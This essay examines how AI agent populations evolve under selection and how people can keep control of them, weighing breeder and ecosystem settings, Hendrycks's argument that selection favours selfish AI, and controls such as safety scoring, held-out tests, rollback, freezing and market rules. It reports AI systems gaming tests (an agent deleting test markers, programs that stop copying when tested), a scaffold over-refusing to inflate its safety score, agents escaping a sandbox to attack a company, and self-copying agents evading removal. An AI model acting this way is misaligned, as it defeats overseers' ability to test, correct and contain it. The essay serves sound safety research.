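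The case is much weaker for sub-agents that share a general language model. Each one can draw on everything the model can do, even if its tools are narrow. A role written in a prompt is also a weak limit, since mutation can rewrite it. The programs in the Hayek machine did have narrow abilities, and people still could not understand all of them.

Replacing a part is also more complicated in an economy than in a fixed team. Suppose overseers replace C, which bids 8 for the last step, with a more careful specialist that spends more on checking and bids only 7. If no other agent bids more than 7, B's profit falls from 3 to 2. B may then leave fewer descendants even though there was nothing wrong with its work, and overseers who inspected only the new specialist would miss this effect.

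## Whether humans keep control over reproduction

Overseers who replace a specialist like C rely on their power to decide what the system copies. If sub-agents could copy themselves onto other computers, deleting one would not end its lineage. Repairing the grader would also have little effect, because the sub-agents would no longer need its payments to reproduce.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026), a paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, distinguishes two settings. In a breeder setting, people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction. In an ecosystem setting, whatever survives and spreads in an open environment becomes more common, and human control erodes. The paper warns that ecosystem settings reliably produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

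The filings economy is a breeder setting, although nobody picks the individual sub-agents. Qi and colleagues chose the reward, wrote the rules for bankruptcy and copying, and could stop the program at any time. Tierra is much closer to an ecosystem because Ray set no score and the programs copied themselves, but he could still switch off the computer. People can therefore give up choosing what counts as success and still keep the power to end the process.

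A breeder setting can turn into an ecosystem setting in several ways. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes passages in which Müller and colleagues describe three of them, and their later reply to him adds the last:

- Copying becomes cheap for outsiders. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter the model, and many users and competitors influence which versions spread.
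- Other people select after the developer does. A company may favour docile agents, but a platform may then favour those that hold users' attention, and criminals those that get past filters.
- Breeding for one trait changes how controllable the agents are. Developers want more capable agents, and more capable agents may be harder to control.
- Agents become able to copy themselves with differences that their copies inherit.

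None of these changes has a sharp boundary, and Rana and Singh object that the distinction will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

Müller and colleagues also suggest that evolving AI could be a major transition in evolution, comparable to the change from single cells to many-celled organisms. One trend they cite is that teams of agents blur what counts as a single AI. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) accepts most of their biology but does not count this trend as evidence of a transition, because ordinary evolution also involves reorganisation and growth in complexity.

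### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that people may lose control even though they start out as the breeders. The argument has five steps:

1. Competition leads companies and governments to hand more decisions to AI agents and to check them less.
2. The resulting population of agents meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
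4. The conditions under which evolution favours altruism will not protect humans from AIs.
5. The most influential agents will therefore be selfish, and will weaken human control further.

The first step doesn't require anyone to decide to give up control. Suppose an agent has spent a year writing successful advertisements from detailed instructions. Its owner finds it more efficient to just ask for a new campaign, and later gives the agent a bank account and the power to hire staff. Owners who refuse to delegate this much lose business to those who do.

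The second step interprets inheritance loosely. Hendrycks counts imitation as inheritance, and also training a model from scratch if its developers reuse earlier designs, data or training environments. This makes Lewontin's conditions easy to meet but weakens the prediction. In the earlier example where one in five offspring failed to inherit a trait, the trait never spread beyond 40% of the population. Selection can build up a particular selfish behaviour over many generations only if models pass it on reliably, which a general resemblance between them does not guarantee.

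Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. The main reason to expect it is that agents with weaker restrictions have more options. Suppose agent X never breaks the law, while agent Y breaks it whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Breaking a certain rule earns 5 and carries a 10% chance of getting caught. If the fine is 40, Y gains 1 on average by breaking the rule. If the fine is 60, Y obeys the rule and does as well as X. As long as Y judges the odds correctly, it never does worse than X on average, so fines alone cannot give X an advantage. X does better only if Y often misjudges the odds, or if the people choosing between them reward the restriction itself, for example by refusing to use agents without it.

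The fourth step concerns how helping others can benefit the helper. An animal that helps its relatives also spreads the genes they share, and one that helps a partner may get help in return. But AIs are not our relatives, and Hendrycks expects that they will eventually be able to reach their goals without people. Selfish agents could then persuade overseers not to switch them off, or make themselves essential to power grids and financial systems. If AIs also build their successors, many generations could pass in minutes.

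Hendrycks presents this as a possibility and accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent it. The broad meaning of "selfish" also weakens the argument. The word can include an AI that does a person's job and leaves them unemployed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also includes AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs. An agent could do either on its owner's instructions, so evidence that such agents spread would not show that they would resist being switched off.

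### The comparison with domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this will produce selfish agents. They argue that Hendrycks changes the meaning of natural selection partway through his argument. The second step needs only Lewontin's conditions, which deliberate breeding also meets, but the third step relies on what happens in nature, where nobody chooses which organisms reproduce.

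Dogs vary in temperament, puppies partly inherit their parents' temperament, and people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. This selection meets all of Lewontin's conditions, but it has made many breeds meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and feral when it has escaped that control. These terms correspond closely to the breeder and ecosystem settings, respectively.

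Boudry and Friederich add that some evolving populations are more Darwinian than others, using a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. The framework compares populations on several scales, such as how accurate copying is, whether small changes produce small differences in fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. AI development is far from the typical biological case because engineers borrow ideas from unrelated systems, replace whole designs at once, and can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the fact that people with foresight choose what survives.

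However, a less Darwinian process isn't necessarily safer. Open Forum compares borrowing code to bacteria picking up ready-made resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, which lets them evolve faster. In Lo and Zhao's model, guided search reached a wrong target as quickly as a right one. Boudry and Friederich also warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe", since an army could breed AIs to be lethal. Their argument supports only the narrower conclusion that, while people do the selecting, the traits that spread depend on what those people reward, and no general law of evolution makes those traits selfish.

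An intelligent agent might work out what its breeders want and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so the objection assumes what it needs to explain. They accept, however, that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe without any gradual evolution of selfishness. Their answer is incomplete because a selfish aim can arise without selection for selfishness. Specialist G, which cared only about its own wealth, did just as well in training as F, which cared about correct answers.

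### The dispute over how close the danger is

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestication is falsely reassuring. Breeders chose animals and plants for traits such as milk production or the size of a corn stalk, which did not affect people's ability to control them. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability, and human control depends on people having more of that ability than the systems do.

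Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But they are a poor test because, as he and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?*, they have no conception of what they are or how people trained them, and companies will have strong reasons to build systems that do. The comparison with milk and corn is also incomplete. People bred dogs directly for obedience, and developers can likewise select for obedience as well as ability. Whether they can keep both depends on how well they can detect disobedience in a system that may understand how it is being tested.

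Boudry turned his essay into a 2026 commentary in *PNAS*, the journal that had published *Evolvable AI*. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks current methods are not close to it. People still set the tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues had described as moving towards an ecosystem. He also thinks language models that appear to deceive are mostly continuing a story as their training text suggests. Deception would evolve only if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations, but AI companies retrain models they catch deceiving people.

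Retraining works against deception that companies detect, but it doesn't favor honest models over those that deceive undetected. In Ofria's experiments with Avida, simple programs evolved to stop copying themselves when he tested them, which is deception in the functional sense that Boudry accepts. Those programs copied themselves, so the result doesn't show that the same is happening to commercial language models.

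*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argued that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As systems become more complex, breeders will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, an agent that causes a disaster once in 100,000 tasks has a 99% chance of passing a test of 1,000 tasks. If it scores well and its copies then carry out a million tasks, they will cause about ten disasters.

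They also argue that deception, whether it evolved or was trained, gives AI systems leverage over people. Systems could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including reproduction with inherited variation, which would make an ecosystem setting possible. They cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases without explicit instruction or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour.

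Finally, they appeal to the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when damage could be serious or irreversible. They conclude that regulators should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This goes further than the declaration, which doesn't settle whether a particular measure is worth its cost. They also note that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's, but a shared intuition is weak evidence about how soon something will happen.

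Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged outward traits, and managed for thousands of years without knowing about genes. That shows breeding can succeed without understanding the mechanism, but rare failures remain a problem. Boudry and Friederich's own paper mentions crops that unexpectedly turned poisonous. Copies of one agent could carry the same fault into many businesses at once.

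Boudry objects that the precautionary principle ignores what people lose by avoiding a technology. He gives nuclear power as an example, because avoiding it led to more deaths from air pollution. But he allows that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks may call for a special rule.

He also argues that current language models can't deceive in their own interest, because a deployed model's future copies don't depend on how well it deceives anyone. This may be true of chatbots, but it isn't true of the sub-agents in Qi and colleagues' economy, where one that got rich by misleading the grader would leave more copies.

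### A closed population with a fixed score

Both sides would place most research populations in the breeder setting. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers select by choosing the tests and the rule for picking parents. Boudry is right that the agents in this arrangement do not control their own reproduction. But agent 114 got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on, so controlling reproduction did not ensure that the highest-scoring agent was the one the researchers wanted.

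While the population stays closed, the researchers can discard such an agent, correct the test and start again from a saved copy. Müller and colleagues therefore want evolutionary systems kept in isolation. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) asks whether isolation is enough, since a deceptive system might behave well until someone releases it.

Isolation can also fail. A reader of Boudry's essay mentioned an incident in July 2026 in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader described this as functional self-preservation and replication. An escape removes one of the barriers between a closed population and an open one, even if the escaped agents leave no altered descendants.

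### A market in which customers choose

In a market, customers, developers and online platforms all do some of the selecting. Müller and colleagues say that when anyone can copy and modify a model, selection looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares selection in a market to the way many separate owners bred dogs and crops without a central plan. He expects differing tastes to produce different kinds of AI, making it less likely that one selfish type takes over.

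Both descriptions are partly right. Darwin described an intermediate case, unconscious selection, in which owners keep the animals they like best without planning to change the breed. Suppose customers can buy answers about company filings from a careful agent or from a quick and confident one, and few of them can check the answers. If they prefer the quick agent, its developer will sell more copies and base the next version on it. People's choices will then have made the answers less reliable, even though nobody wanted that.

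Differences in customers' tastes offer little protection against a fault that most of them can't see. Boudry replies that the harm in such cases comes from human motives such as profit rather than from blind evolution, as when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive. The source of the harm affects who is to blame more than how much harm occurs. It also affects what can be done, since governments can regulate the companies that sell agents.

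Competition doesn't always make products worse. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Passengers cared about crashes, investigators examined accidents, and the costs of a serious failure could help bankrupt an airline, as happened to Pan Am after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are hard to understand.

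These examples suggest that a market will select for safety when customers or regulators can see the harm and penalize the seller for it. An agent that gives its user a wrong answer may lose that user, but one that helps its user evade a filter gives them a reason to buy it again, even though it harms other people.

### Agents that copy themselves without permission

If agents copy themselves without permission, nobody chooses which ones reproduce. Those that obtain computing time and avoid removal leave the most copies. But evolution requires variation as well as copying. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread without mutating, so selection has little variation to act on.

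Trying to remove such agents could make the survivors harder to remove. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria. Suppose 100 out of a million copies have a trait that helps them evade removal. Each sweep by defenders removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, and both kinds multiply at the same rate between sweeps.

| Sweeps completed | Share of copies that are evasive |
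|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 93% |

Weaker control would select less strongly for evasion. If each sweep removed half of the ordinary copies and none of the evasive ones, evasive copies would take 14 sweeps to become the majority.

According to Müller and colleagues, any control that isn't completely effective will select for the ability to get around it. But an imperfect control can still succeed. In the table's example, each sweep misses half of the evasive copies, so their numbers fall unless they at least double between sweeps, and frequent sweeps could eliminate them. Agents that can rewrite themselves to get past a particular defence would be harder to eliminate because they would not have to wait for a lucky mutation.

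All the parties agree that people should not let AI systems evolve this way in the open. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion in this case, because agents that competed for survival over many generations could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but expects some to get loose eventually, by accident or through malice.

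They disagree about what would follow. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement of the April paper, warns that an efficient self-copying system would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. It adds that the system would not need superior intelligence to do this, since even the rabies virus manipulates its hosts. Boudry argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting the feral ones.

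Neither comparison is conclusive. Parasites that depend on their hosts lose out if they kill them all, and Tierra's parasites suffered when they crowded out their hosts. But an agent that needed only computers and electricity might not depend on people in the same way. However, feral agents would start with the traits their developers had bred into them. A reader of Boudry's earlier essay observed that feral dogs keep many domestic traits, so some docility might last for a time.

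Boudry and Friederich also describe a possibility that fits neither setting, in which an intelligent agent outside human control might plan its own changes and choose its own successors without blind trial and error. They would not call this natural selection, but people would still have lost control over reproduction.

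## Ways to steer selection and test whole populations

As long as people control reproduction, they can change what a population is scored on, limit what it copies, or stop it evolving while they test it. They can also change the rules its members trade under. Most of the evidence about these measures comes from single lineages of programs or agents, and little comes from populations whose members compete.

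### Scoring safety as well as ability

Lin and colleagues argue that a library of tools will lose its safety checks if the score used to select tools doesn't include safety. A tool that validates its input or checks permissions takes longer than one that doesn't, so it is at a disadvantage in every round of selection. The obvious remedy is to include safety in the score.

Rosser and Foerster (2025) tried this in *AgentBreeder* on "scaffolds", programs that organise calls to a language model into a team, for example by making several agents debate. Evolution starts from seven scaffolds written by people. In each of 20 generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten new ones, each by altering one scaffold or combining two. Each new scaffold gets separate scores for capability and safety. For the safety score, a language model checks the team's answers to 100 adversarial prompts against a list of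 principles published by Anthropic.

AgentBreeder picks parents from the Pareto front, which contains every scaffold that no other scaffold beats on one score without scoring lower on the other. Adding the two scores would let high capability make up for poor safety. Suppose scaffold A scores 80 for capability and 30 for safety, B scores 70 and 60, and C scores 65 and 50. C is excluded because B is better at both, but either A or B can become a parent. To preserve variety, AgentBreeder groups similar scaffolds and finds a separate front for each group.

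Rosser and Foerster ran the system separately with each of three capability tests. Each cell in the table gives the best score among the starting scaffolds, followed by the score of the evolved scaffold they selected.

| Capability test | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 78.0 → 62.0 | 40.8 → 86.0 | 87.2 → 83.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81.6 → 84.0 | 40.8 → 84.4 | 87.2 → 76.0 |
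| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.4 → 36.8 | 40.8 → 49.2 | 87.2 → 86.8 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4%, with capability maintained or improved. The gains in the three runs were about 111%, 107% and 21%, but the scaffold from the DROP run is 16 points less capable than the best starting scaffold. They selected it because they made their final choice by adding the safety and capability scores, so a large gain in safety could outweigh the loss in capability. The capability gains in the other two runs are within the margin of error. Selecting for safety clearly raised the safety score in two of the three runs, but it reduced capability in one of those and probably reduced helpfulness in the other.

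When AgentBreeder scored scaffolds on capability alone, their safety rose slightly. This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues' findings, but AgentBreeder doesn't penalize scaffolds for computing time, so a safety check doesn't lower a scaffold's score unless it worsens an answer. A run that penalized computing time and ignored safety would show whether this explains the difference.

In another run, Rosser and Foerster rewarded unsafe answers to model a designer who unknowingly uses a wrong score. The least safe evolved scaffold was about as capable as the starting ones, so the designer could not have detected the problem from its performance on ordinary tasks. However, it was only slightly less safe than the least safe starting scaffold, and the difference could be noise.

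*SHE* (2026) evolves the safety rules around an agent, not the agent itself. On kinds of risk not used in the evolution, the evolved rules had the lowest harm score of the methods compared, 9.8%, and the agent refused 86.4% of harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Evolved safety rules can therefore work on kinds of risk they were not selected for.

Designers also have to decide whether to score sub-agents on their own results or against each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that selection on relative performance can favour spite, because one agent's loss becomes another's gain. Suppose two sub-agents each earn 5, but one could reduce its rival's earnings to 2 by accepting 4 itself. Doing so would turn a tie into a lead of 2. In a large population, a sub-agent gains less from harming any single rival.

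### Keeping some tests out of selection

A safety score is itself a proxy. One scaffold in the GPQA run scored 95.2 for safety, partly because it refused to answer questions outside its field and the safety test counted these refusals as safe answers. Rosser and Foerster detected this with a separate helpfulness test, on which the scaffold scored 49.6, compared with about 87 for the starting scaffolds. They had not used that test to choose parents, so the population had not evolved to pass it.

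Sub-agents can evolve to pass a hidden test if its results affect which of them survive. Ofria's test for fast copying was hidden from his programs, but they evolved to pass it because he deleted the mutants that failed. Overseers therefore need at least one test whose results never determine which sub-agents the system copies or removes.

Even such a test loses some of its value when overseers use it to decide which populations to keep. Suppose nine out of ten runs produce an unsafe population, and a held-out test catches 90% of the unsafe populations and passes all the safe ones. If overseers discard each failure and run the same evolution again until a population passes, that population has a 47% chance of being unsafe, because 9 unsafe populations pass for every 10 safe ones. Repeating the run selects among whole populations, with the held-out test as the score. Overseers would do better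 to find out why the first population failed, change the starting prompts or the score used within the evolution, and test the next population on new cases.

### Limits on copying and inheritance

In the filings economy, software creates new sub-agents without anyone's approval. The simplest restriction is a limit on how many it may create per generation. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit that takes effect when an agent starts creating others unusually fast, isolating the agent and restricting its computing resources. A limit on speed gives overseers more time between generations but doesn't change which traits spread.

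Designers can also decide which parts of a system its descendants can remove. If a check on the fiscal period is only a sentence in a prompt, it can disappear in the next rewrite. If ordinary software runs the check before every final answer, no rewrite can remove it and no sub-agent can save money by skipping it. *Prime Agent* (2026) uses a similar division for a single agent, which can add notes, skills and sub-agents but cannot change its base prompt. The protected part has to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent may not follow instructions to leave it alone. Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed certain markers despite such instructions.

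Overseers can also keep reintroducing sub-agents they have already tested. Suppose 10% of a population starts with an unwanted trait, and carriers leave 1.5 times as many descendants as the others. If a fifth of each new generation consists of copies of tested sub-agents without the trait, the trait's share levels off at 40% instead of approaching 100%. If half of each generation consists of such copies, the share falls below 0.5% within ten generations. But a useful new trait with the same advantage would disappear just as quickly, so a population controlled this strictly would hardly evolve.

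Overseers also need to know which sub-agent descended from which. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools, merged models, reward models and deployment settings. Prime Agent already records the trigger and purpose of each edit. If a rewrite in the fifth generation removed the fiscal-period check, these records would identify every sub-agent descended from it. They would miss sub-agents that lost the check in a separate rewrite or acquired a bad behavior from a shared memory.

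### Restoring an earlier version

Good records let overseers return to an earlier version when something goes wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, tested several ways of doing this on programs that language models repeatedly edited to make them more efficient. The programs had to check permissions before acting. A typical improvement was to save the result of a check and repeat the check only when the permission's version number changed. This was safe under the original rules.

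The experimenters then changed the rules so that someone further up could withdraw a permission without changing its version number. Programs that relied on saved results kept acting without permission. The original program, which checked the permission every time, remained correct.

After the rules changed, the system kept choosing an unsafe program in 22 of 48 histories, although its archive held a correct one every time. The archive still ranked programs by their old scores, which were higher for the unsafe ones. When Zhang and colleagues retested the archived programs under the new rules, the system chose a correct program in all 48 histories. Tests not used for selection still found unsafe behaviour in three of these choices in one comparison and six in a longer one.

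A system also needs a rule for when every candidate fails. Keeping the current program until a better one appears, as many would, can leave an unsafe program running. This happened in each of 14 cases where the current program and two proposed repairs had all failed, and going back to the original program restored safety in all 14. But the original will not always be safe, and some programs that had recently passed the old tests failed the new ones.

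The safest general rule in the study was to restore an earlier version only if it passes the current tests, and to pause if none does. In the main experiment, every history that followed this rule ended with a fully correct program. These programs still cost over 43% less to run than the original on average, not counting testing.

These were lineages of single programs, and a population is harder to restore. A restored filings specialist might be outbid by the current members, or might pass its results to a page reader that now takes different input. A useful backup would contain every sub-agent with its bid and balance, the grader, and the exact version of the language model. If the model's provider has withdrawn that version, overseers can restore the prompts but perhaps not the behaviour.

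### Freezing the population

Freezing a population means stopping births, removals and rewriting, so that the sub-agents people use are the ones that overseers tested. Overseers also have to freeze memories, because the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested became much less likely to refuse harmful requests when the only change was added stored experience.

A frozen population can still become unsafe when the world changes. In the permission experiments, 22 of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised became unsafe when the rules changed, although their code was unchanged and had passed every earlier test. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore argues for checking safety both when a system accepts an update and when it uses the result.

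The main drawback of freezing is that the system stops learning. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) describes an agent that plays games whose rules it has to discover. It writes its own skills, notes and sub-agents as it plays, and 62% of its actions came from skills it had saved earlier. It scored 20.5% on 25 games, while another agent that used the same language model but saved almost nothing scored 8.3%. An agent frozen before its first game would have none of the saved skills.

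Learning doesn't always help, however. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of simulated trading tasks and tested frozen copies after each one. When the new tasks resembled the old ones, six of eight methods for updating an agent's memory or skills did better than an agent that learned nothing. Only four did better when the market data looked different or the opponents had changed. No method reliably replaced a learned rule that had stopped being true.

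Results on safety are also mixed. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) compares fixed and adapting versions of a system that protects agents. The fixed version did best overall on new safety scenarios, but experience gained during use helped more against new attacks. Keeping the system fixed therefore seems most harmful where opponents keep changing.

Developers can get some of both by evolving one population in isolation while customers use a frozen copy of an earlier one. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) does this for a single agent. A new version stays separate until it passes checks that it is better at current tasks, can still do old ones, and is valid. The version in use is always somewhat out of date, and the method's reliability depends on how good these checks are.

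### Testing the population as a whole

Freezing gives overseers time to test, but tests of individual agents can miss errors that accumulate as agents build on each other's work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, it used the new text to answer factual questions about the original articles. Accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost only about 6% of the answers that the previous version still supported, which might seem acceptable in a test of one rewriter.

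Testing the whole system can also show where to intervene. Shao and colleagues' tests of their evolved workflow pointed to the step that combined answers. They added a safety reminder to that step's prompt, and safety improved.

Testing the population as a whole also takes far fewer tasks than testing every member. The roughly 300 tasks needed to test one sub-agent are enough to test a population of any size. The tasks have to reach the sub-agents as they would in normal use, through the auction if there is one. The result is an average, so the test could miss a dangerous sub-agent that rarely wins.

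The result becomes outdated as the population changes, so overseers need a rule for when to test again. They could retest whenever a lineage's share has grown by more than five percentage points. If the carriers of the harmful trait in the earlier example formed one lineage, this rule would trigger a new test in the second generation, just as violations passed the limit. The rule would fail if the model that rewrites prompts added the trait to every lineage at once, because no lineage's share would change.

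If overseers have already measured each kind of sub-agent, they can sometimes calculate the new rate from each kind's share of the work, without another test. This works only while each kind behaves as it did when it was measured.

Overseers can test whether a sub-agent's behaviour depends on the other members by changing which ones it works with. Zong and colleagues recommend pairing current agents with earlier versions of their partners, removing one component at a time, and using evaluators that took no part in the evolution. For example, a page reader that works well only with the latest version of the filings specialist may have adapted to that specialist's mistakes. Zong and colleagues offer these as research directions and have not developed them into a procedure.

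Changing the language model should also trigger a new test, even if the prompts stay the same. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of agents played a cooperation game and passed successful strategies to later generations. Agents running on Claude cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. Those on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those on Gemini often fell below 60%. The same kind of selection produced different populations depending on the model. These models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

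### Rules for trade between agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think general intelligence could first appear in a network of specialised agents that trade with each other. They propose a controlled market with limited connections to the outside world. Each agent, including those created by other agents, would have a permanent identity tied to a legally responsible owner. Tamper-proof records would show who did what, and an agent's registered role would determine which tools and data it could use.

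A sub-agent's reputation would limit its access to important work, but it is unclear how much of that reputation its children should inherit. A lineage can escape a bad reputation by reproducing if every child starts with a clean record, but if children inherit a good reputation, customers will trust sub-agents that nobody has tested. The same problem affects the safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more to cover the cost of their checks.

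Agents would also deposit a bond before taking on risky work and lose it if they caused harm. In the earlier example, a sub-agent that owned only 20 saved 1 per task by skipping a check, at the risk of one accident in every 100 tasks. If it had more than 100 at stake, it would lose more on average by skipping the check than it saved. If overseers detected only half of the accidents, it would need more than 200 at stake for this to hold.

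Selection, however, acts on each sub-agent's own outcome, not on the average. Most careless sub-agents would get through a generation without an accident, keep their bonds and end up richer than the careful ones, so a system that bred only from the richest would copy them. Insurance, which Tomašev and colleagues also propose, avoids this problem because sub-agents pay for it regularly. If careless sub-agents paid a premium of 10 per task, equal to the average damage they cause, they would fall behind immediately. But to charge them that premium, the insurer would need to know which sub-agents run the check.

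Monitoring software would watch the market for danger signs, such as a rapid increase in transactions, and slow or stop trading when it found them. The response has to be automatic because markets can crash within minutes. On 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, partly because of high-speed trading programs. Tomašev and colleagues want the exact triggers kept secret, since agents could learn to stay just below a known limit. But if the system removed every agent that crossed a limit, the population could still adapt to it, because only agents that stayed below it would survive.

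They present a design but no experiment, and acknowledge that many of its parts are not yet fully developed. Developers have tried some parts separately. The filings economy restricts each specialist to one tool. A system called CaMeL controls where data can flow, so an agent that reads a malicious instruction still can't send private files to an outsider.

Experience with taxes is less encouraging. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on transactions to discourage floods of messages, but note that it would have drawbacks. In the Hayek machine, Baum and Durdanovic had to keep a similar charge for computation extremely low to avoid a collapse. Learning agents can also undermine good rules. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, automated bidders in second-price auctions may never settle on honest bids, even though honest bidding is the best strategy in a single auction.

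### Measuring how evolvable a system is

All these controls cost money, so regulators need a way to decide which systems require them. Rana and Singh propose assessing five properties that together show whether a system contains a working evolutionary loop. They mention Continual Harness as a reason for urgency. Applied to the version that Karten describes, the assessment gives these results:

| Property | Continual Harness |
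|---|---|
| Creates new instances by itself | Partly: it creates sub-agents for particular subtasks, but not copies of the whole system |
| Keeps changes that later versions inherit | Yes: prompt, notes, skills and sub-agents last throughout a game |
| Produces variation | Yes: a language model rewrites all four after successes and failures |
| Is under selection | Weakly: game results guide the rewriting, but no rival copies compete to survive |
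| Can act on the outside world | Barely: it runs code in a sandbox and makes moves in a game |

Continual Harness is therefore a single agent that keeps revising itself, without the competing descendants that would make it a population. Qi and colleagues' economy would get a clear yes for the first four properties. The assessment is useful because it distinguishes the two systems, which the label "self-improving" doesn't.

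Rana and Singh also list conditions for releasing a system. It must not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and it must run in a sandbox. Every variant must carry a signature that its developer can revoke. An independent party must log its riskier actions, and it must pass shutdown tests planned in advance. Continual Harness meets the sandbox condition, and none of the tools Karten lists would let it rent computers or deploy itself. He does not mention signatures, independent logs or shutdown tests.

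Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but they give only yes-or-no conditions and don't say how much variation or selection is too much. Regulators could, for example, measure how many surviving copies an agent produces, on average, without human approval. A lineage grows when this number is above one and shrinks when it is below. Continual Harness would score zero because it doesn't copy itself. But sub-agents in a closed economy of constant size would average about one while posing little danger to anyone outside, so regulators would also have to consider what the agents can reach.
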